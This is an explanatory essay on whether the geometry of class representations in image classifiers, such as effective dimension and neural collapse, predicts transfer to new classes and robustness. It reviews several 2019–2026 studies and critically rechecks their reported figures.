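The formulas of Wakhloo and colleagues and of Shang and colleagues require a network's activity on the new stimuli. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well image classifiers would support the recognition of new classes without this activity, using how the networks represent the classes they were trained on. Networks whose activity varied in more dimensions within each class usually did better, even when their accuracy on the original classes was no higher. This seems to contradict other studies, in which better networks had lower-dimensional activity.

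### How many dimensions the classes need

Images of dogs produce a cloud of points in a network's activity space. Researchers call this cloud, with the space between its points filled in, a *class manifold*. Chou and colleagues measured the manifolds in the penultimate layer because the final layer is a linear readout of that layer's activity.

To measure how well the classes are separated, the method projects the activity onto a random subspace. The probability that a linear readout can separate the classes increases with the number of dimensions in the subspace. The *critical dimension*, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions for which this probability is at least one half. A low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate even when the activity is projected onto few dimensions. *Manifold capacity* is the number of classes, P, divided by N_crit.

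The theory behind the measures, called GLUE, splits the critical dimension into three parts. For each random direction t, it finds the point in each cloud that matters most for separating the classes, called the *anchor point*. It then divides each anchor point into a centre, which is the class's average anchor point, and a deviation from that centre. Averaging over many random directions gives three numbers:

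- A is the squared length of t's projection onto the space that the anchor points span. It equals N_crit.
- B is the same quantity for the deviations alone.
- C is a version of B in which large centres reduce the contribution of the deviations.

The effective dimension D, radius R and utility Ψ are then

D = B/P, R = √(C/(B − C)), Ψ = C/A,

and substituting these shows that

N_crit = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)).

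The formula is therefore an identity, and it adds only an interpretation of its parts. The effective dimension, D, reflects how many directions the images of a class vary in, with most weight on the points that matter for classification. The radius, R, is the size of this variation relative to the centres. For spherical clouds in random positions, D and R are the dimension and radius of the spheres.

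Utility lies between 0 and 1. If every cloud shrinks to a point, C goes to 0 but A does not, so utility goes to 0. Chou and colleagues interpret low utility as a sign that the network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them.

Clouds of different shapes can be equally easy to separate. With two classes and Ψ = 0.9, the critical dimension is 5.6 both for wide clouds that vary in few directions (R = 1, D = 5) and for narrow clouds that vary in many (R = 0.5, D = 12.5). *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, by an overlapping team, found this kind of difference among recurrent networks.

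The extra directions could help with new classes. Two networks may both sort circles from triangles perfectly, but a new readout could identify colour only from a network that also retains colour information.

### Ten familiar classes and a hundred new ones

Chou and colleagues trained networks from five families of architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. They used two optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights). For each combination of architecture and optimiser, they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds, which makes 48 networks per combination. All the networks had a training accuracy above 99 per cent and a test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent.

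The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its penultimate layer to recognise new classes. The probe learned from labelled examples in CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes don't overlap with the original ten, or in ImageNet, a much larger collection. The test therefore measured how well a new readout could classify unfamiliar kinds of image using the frozen layers. The geometric measures used only images of the original ten classes.

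A conference poster by Chou and colleagues gives the correlations for 16 settings, each combining one architecture, one optimiser and one set of new classes. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations for eight of the measures.

| Measure on the original classes | Correlation with accuracy on new classes |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 to 0.94 |
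| Average distance within a class | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 to 0.94 |
| Neural collapse score | −0.50 to 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 to 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 to 0.76 |

Numerical rank counts the directions in which a class has at least a thousandth of its largest variance. The neural collapse score compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. (A sentence on the poster has larger dimension and utility indicating failure, but this contradicts both the correlations and the paper and looks like a slip.)

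Test accuracy did not reliably predict transfer, and its correlation with transfer was negative in nine of the 16 settings. The effective dimension and utility were the most consistent measures, but simpler ones often did about as well. The participation ratio, calculated for each class and averaged, had a correlation of at least 0.67 in all but two settings. The main advantage of the more elaborate theory was that its measures did not fail in those two settings.

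The networks were only roughly equal in accuracy. They ranged from 88 to 95 per cent, so the worst made more than twice as many errors as the best. Networks within a setting differed only in learning rate, weight decay and random seed. Strong weight decay, for example, might lower both the dimension and the accuracy on new classes without one causing the other. Chou and colleagues did not change the dimension directly and list such interventions as future work.

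### Two sets of weights for each architecture

The second test used networks that other people had trained. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of weights for many image classifiers, and the newer set is more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues took 20 such pairs and measured the effective dimension and utility on ImageNet images. They predicted that the set with the higher values would transfer better, but made no prediction unless both differences exceeded the combined standard errors. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including pets, flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

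The table gives five of the pairs, with the older weights first.

| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | Effective dimension | Accuracy on aircraft | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | 78.0%, 80.9% | 11.1, 8.6 | 42.8%, 25.9% | 8 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3%, 82.3% | 9.5, 9.1 | 35.5%, 23.2% | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.5%, 81.6% | 9.2, 10.6 | 27.6%, 28.0% | 8 of 9 |
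| Vision transformer L/16 | 85.2%, 88.1% | 9.6, 6.5 | 45.5%, 55.8% | 4 of 9 |
| Vision transformer H/14 | 85.7%, 88.6% | 9.9, 8.3 | 46.9%, 55.2% | 1 of 9 |

Overall, the predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Chou and colleagues compare this with 37 per cent for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

These totals don't quite match the description of the experiment. The paper's text refers to 15 architectures with a verdict, but its table has 14, which makes 126 comparisons at nine datasets each. The poster's version of the table includes a fifteenth, a ResNeXt, with five correct predictions out of nine. Adding it would give 97 of 135, or 72 per cent.

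The figure for ordinary accuracy, 37.22 per cent, equals 67 out of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 architectures. It doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 126 or 135. On the 126 comparisons in the table, ordinary accuracy was right 40 times, or 32 per cent, so using the same comparisons for both measures would favour geometry slightly more.

If 67 of 180 is the right reading, the newer weights did better in exactly half (27 of 54) of the comparisons for the six architectures missing from the table. The method therefore seems to have been inconclusive mostly where neither set of weights had an overall advantage, which is a point in its favour.

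However, the much simpler rule of always choosing the older weights would have done almost as well, getting 85 of the 126 comparisons right (67 per cent). The two rules disagree only on Wide ResNet-50-2, the one architecture in the table whose newer weights had the higher dimension, so geometry's advantage of seven comparisons comes entirely from that architecture. Other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, were right in 62 to 76 per cent of their predictions, so some did better than effective dimension and utility.

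### One training recipe, many networks

A training recipe shared by many of the newer weights may explain why the older weights did better. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the recipe used for the newer weights of ResNet-152 and three related networks. It trains for 600 passes through the images, up from 90 for the earlier ResNet-50. It also adds label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below complete certainty, and two methods that blend pairs of images and their labels. PyTorch later updated most of its other classifiers. The article doesn't mention the RegNets, which make up eight of the 14 architectures in the table, so it is unclear whether they had the same recipe.

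If the 14 architectures all used the same old and new training recipes, they partly repeat one comparison between those recipes. The nine datasets are not independent either, because all the probes for a given set of weights use the same frozen features. The evidence is therefore weaker than 126 independent comparisons would be.

Earlier work showed that changing only the loss function, which defines the error that training minimises, can affect transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions. Seven of the eight alternatives to the standard loss significantly improved ImageNet accuracy, but linear probes on the resulting networks did worse on most other datasets. Label smoothing, for example, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0 to 77.6 per cent but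 lowered accuracy at identifying car models from 60.3 to 54.8 per cent. A loss based on cosine similarity gave 77.9 per cent on ImageNet and only 36.7 per cent on cars.

The more accurate networks had also collapsed the variation within each class. Because Kornblith and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same, the loss function must have caused both the collapse and the poorer transfer. This is stronger evidence than the PyTorch comparison, though it still doesn't isolate the effect of the collapse.

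The effect also depended on the new task. Label smoothing lowered accuracy on cars and flowers but raised it on cat and dog breeds. Similarly, the newer weights for all eight RegNets did worse on cars and flowers, and those for seven of the eight did better on pets. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so a network that separates them sharply has already learned much of the pet task. ImageNet hardly distinguishes car models, so the probe has to rely on details that vary within an ImageNet class.

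A shared training recipe would explain why so many predictions came out the same way, but geometry can still be useful. The recipe may have worsened transfer by compressing the classes, in which case the measures correctly detected its effect. Wide ResNet-50-2 is the most informative case because its newer weights did not have the usual drop in dimension and transferred better on eight of the nine datasets. More cases like this would show whether geometry predicts transfer better than knowledge of how a network was trained.

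### The two largest vision transformers

The method did badly on the two largest networks in the table, which are both vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). It was right on four of nine datasets for L/16 and one of nine for H/14. The L/16 weights had the largest fall in dimension of any pair, from 9.6 to 6.5, so a larger fall did not mean a more reliable prediction. Without the three vision transformers, the method would have been right in 80 of 99 comparisons, or 81 per cent.

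The file names that Chou and colleagues list indicate that one set of transformer weights combines a pretrained network with a linear classifier for ImageNet, while the other comes from fine-tuning the whole network end to end. The two sets are therefore not an older and a newer recipe in the usual sense. ImageNet is not really the data that shaped the network in the first set, so a measure of how far a network has specialised in its training classes may mean something different there.

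Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the effective dimension of all three transformers, as expected if fine-tuning makes networks more specialised. But H/14 also became better at recognising aircraft, cars, and plant and animal species, with its accuracy on species rising from 59.6 to 69.8 per cent. A network can therefore lose dimensions within its training classes and still gain features that help with new ones.

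One set of weights may also lose its advantage over another if the whole network can keep learning. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars, both sets reached similar accuracy, although networks starting from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first. Kornblith and colleagues had found the same for loss functions. After full fine-tuning, networks trained with the standard loss and with label smoothing averaged 86.2 and 86.3 per cent across eight datasets. They also found that the loss mainly affected the last third of the network, which suggests that the earlier layers still held much of the information missing from the final features.

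### Collapsed classes

Chou and colleagues give two cases in which higher dimension does not predict better performance. One is untrained networks, which have very high-dimensional class manifolds but generalise poorly because their activity is organised only by chance. The rule "prefer the higher dimension" can therefore hold only among trained networks with similar accuracy.

The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the original images, for example with added noise, fog or pixelation. The classes stayed the same, so the networks used their own readouts. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on the corrupted images, though not in every case, and the relation between dimension and performance no longer held.

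Results on the original task can even have the opposite sign. A 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues, which Chou and colleagues cite, found that networks with lower intrinsic dimensionality in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy. *Neural collapse* is a more extreme form of the same tendency. As *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), by Galanti, György and Hutter, describes it, training draws the features of each class towards their mean, so that the variance within a class becomes negligible beside the distances between class means. Researchers often measure it as

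NC1 = (1/P) · Tr(Σ_W·Σ_B⁺),

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance between class means and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. Complete collapse gives a score of 0.

According to *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, Galanti and colleagues showed theoretically that a completely collapsed network can have a small error on new classes even with few labelled examples, even though it has discarded every difference between the images in a class. This requires many original classes, many examples of each, and new classes drawn at random from the same distribution as the original ones.

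These conditions help reconcile the theory with the CIFAR-10 results. If a network has learned to separate a thousand randomly drawn classes, the features that separate them will probably also separate a few more classes from the same source. CIFAR-10's ten classes are a much smaller sample. When they collapse completely, their means span at most nine dimensions, and a linear probe for a hundred new classes then depends on whatever features the frozen layers happen to produce for unfamiliar images. Fine distinctions between car models or aircraft variants differ systematically from the broader distinctions in ImageNet, so they violate the assumption of a common distribution even though ImageNet has a thousand classes.

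### The same word for different dimensions

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Ansuini and colleagues measured intrinsic dimensionality, whereas effective dimension is closer to embedding dimensionality. A network could have a low intrinsic dimensionality and a high effective dimension.

The result also depends on whether the calculation treats each class separately or pools all the images. For example, two networks might each have ten classes. In network A, the class centres have a variance of 1 along each of nine directions, and the images within a class vary along only two further directions, with a variance of 0.01. In network B, the centres vary mainly along one direction (the nine variances are 6, three of 1 and five of 0.2), and the images within a class vary along 20 further directions, with a variance of 0.01.

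| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, all images pooled | 9.0 | 2.7 |
| Participation ratio within a class | 2 | 20 |

A ranks higher on the pooled measure, which mostly reflects how the class centres are arranged. B ranks higher on the within-class measure, which reflects what remains after removing those centres.

Yadav (2026) used the pooled measure in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. Across 52 ImageNet classifiers, networks with a higher participation ratio in the last layer tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. The correlation was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. The calculation used 2,000 images, about two per class, so it can have captured little of the variation within classes. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 58 to 86 per cent, so the study did not compare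 equally accurate networks.

The same study shows how the layer affects the result. More accurate classifiers also had stronger compression, defined as

log(dimension of the last layer / dimension of the first layer),

where more negative values mean more compression. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.65. At first this seems to contradict the result for the last layer, but both can hold if the more accurate networks have an especially high dimension in the first layer. "High dimension is good" and "compression is good" were thus both true of the same 52 classifiers.

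For text, the relation between last-layer dimension and accuracy reversed. Yadav fine-tuned eight language encoders to classify sentences as positive or negative, and the correlation was −0.96. The most accurate model had a dimension of 1.27 and the least accurate had 4.43. The number of classes may explain this better than Yadav's account, which is that training rewards compact class boundaries, because image classifiers are trained in much the same way. If two classes collapse completely to their means, they lie on a line, so a perfect two-class classifier would have a dimension of 1. With three classes the dimension would be at most 2, and the best of four models on a three-class task had a dimension of 1.89. With a thousand classes the limit is 999, so better separation can raise the dimension.

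### Interventions with noise

Yadav also tried to show that geometry causally affects accuracy. Adding noise to the penultimate layer of three CIFAR-10 networks raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But noise damages the information that the readout uses, so it would lower accuracy whether or not dimension mattered. The size of the effect also varied widely between networks. In a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the participation ratio rose by 219, whereas in a DenseNet, it fell by 76 points when the ratio rose by 666.

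The opposite intervention was more informative. Yadav kept only the main principal components of the activity. All three networks kept practically all their accuracy with nine components and lost 2 to 3 percentage points with eight. We would expect this if the readout depends mainly on the ten class means, which span nine dimensions. The other dimensions contributed almost nothing to the original task. Testing new classes after removing those dimensions would have shown directly whether they matter for transfer, but Yadav did not do this.

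### Robustness within a training run

In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) found that simpler class structure went with better performance. They mainly studied a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared checkpoints saved during training rather than finished networks. Most of the tests kept the original classes but changed the images, for example by using newly collected photographs or corrupted images.

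Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours of the same class in the activity space, which turns each class into a graph. One measure, called *torsion*, is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. It is higher when there are more ways to connect all the points without forming a loop. The other is the *curvature* of the link between two neighbours,

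κ = 1 − (cost of moving one point's neighbourhood onto the other's) / (distance between the points),

which is positive when their neighbourhoods largely overlap.

Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on the shifted images, with rank correlations of −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. These relations broke down when the researchers shuffled the labels or rewired the graphs, so they depend on how the classes are arranged. Simpler measures correlated with accuracy at least as strongly, at 0.93 for anisotropy, which reflects how unevenly the activity is spread over directions, and −0.91 for the average length of the activity patterns.

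Hazratian and Zia don't report how well ordinary accuracy would have predicted the same results. Networks usually improve on both familiar and shifted images during training, so many quantities that change steadily over that time would correlate with robustness. In one test, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest torsion gave the best available network, with 89.75 per cent accuracy. But that checkpoint came from epoch 199, at the end of training, so someone might have chosen it without measuring anything. Choosing by curvature gave a checkpoint from epoch 60 with 71.25 per cent accuracy.

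This study and the transfer results differ in what the readout has to do. When the classes stay the same, the readout should ignore variation within a class, so a network that has suppressed it has fewer ways to fail, but a readout for new classes needs some of that variation. For example, a network that discards colour can still sort circles from triangles under a coloured light, but it can't learn to sort red from blue. Choosing a network by its dimension therefore requires knowing what kind of new input it will receive.

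### Shortcuts or lost detail

Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility are signs of *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that merely correlates with the right answer. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them, then fail on a cow on a beach. A network that depends on a few such features would have low-dimensional classes. But they did not test whether their low-dimensional networks relied on shortcuts, and they left the idea's theoretical basis to future work.

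Lost detail would explain the transfer results equally well. A network could recognise dogs by appropriate features and discard everything that distinguishes one dog from another. Its classes would be low-dimensional and a probe for breeds would do badly, but the network would still recognise a dog in an unusual place. Testing the networks on familiar objects against unfamiliar backgrounds could distinguish the two explanations. The corrupted images don't distinguish them, because fog and noise leave a grassy background in place.

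If a low-dimensional network uses shortcuts and a high-dimensional one does not, they use different strategies to classify the original images. But they may use the same strategy if the low-dimensional network has only discarded unused detail. The high-dimensional network's extra dimensions would then be auxiliary features of the kind that Theiss and colleagues describe, which can change without affecting the network's output. Geometry would still help predict what a new readout could learn, but it would not reveal a different strategy for the original task.

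### Language models

Researchers have not yet tested the forecast properly on language models. Yadav measured 15 of them, including versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, on news articles from four categories, but did not measure how accurately they classified the articles. Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and the dimension of the last layer, and treats that dimension as a sign of quality. The formula for compression includes this dimension, so the two should correlate to some extent, and the correlation can't show that either quantity predicts performance.

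*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses manifold capacity to track how the separation of concepts in a language model changes as the model reasons. It describes applications of manifold capacity to language models as still at an early stage, and it does not aim to predict behaviour on unfamiliar tasks.

The closest approach to a forecast is *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026). It measures how well a model's representations preserve the way expressions are built from their parts, and reports that this predicts how the model handles new combinations of familiar components. The measure is more closely related to the additive codes that Uselis and colleagues studied in image encoders than to the number of dimensions in a class. Choosing classes is also harder for language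 models. An image classifier has a fixed list of them, but a model that predicts the next word can use the same sentence in many ways, and variation that is irrelevant to one use may be essential to another.
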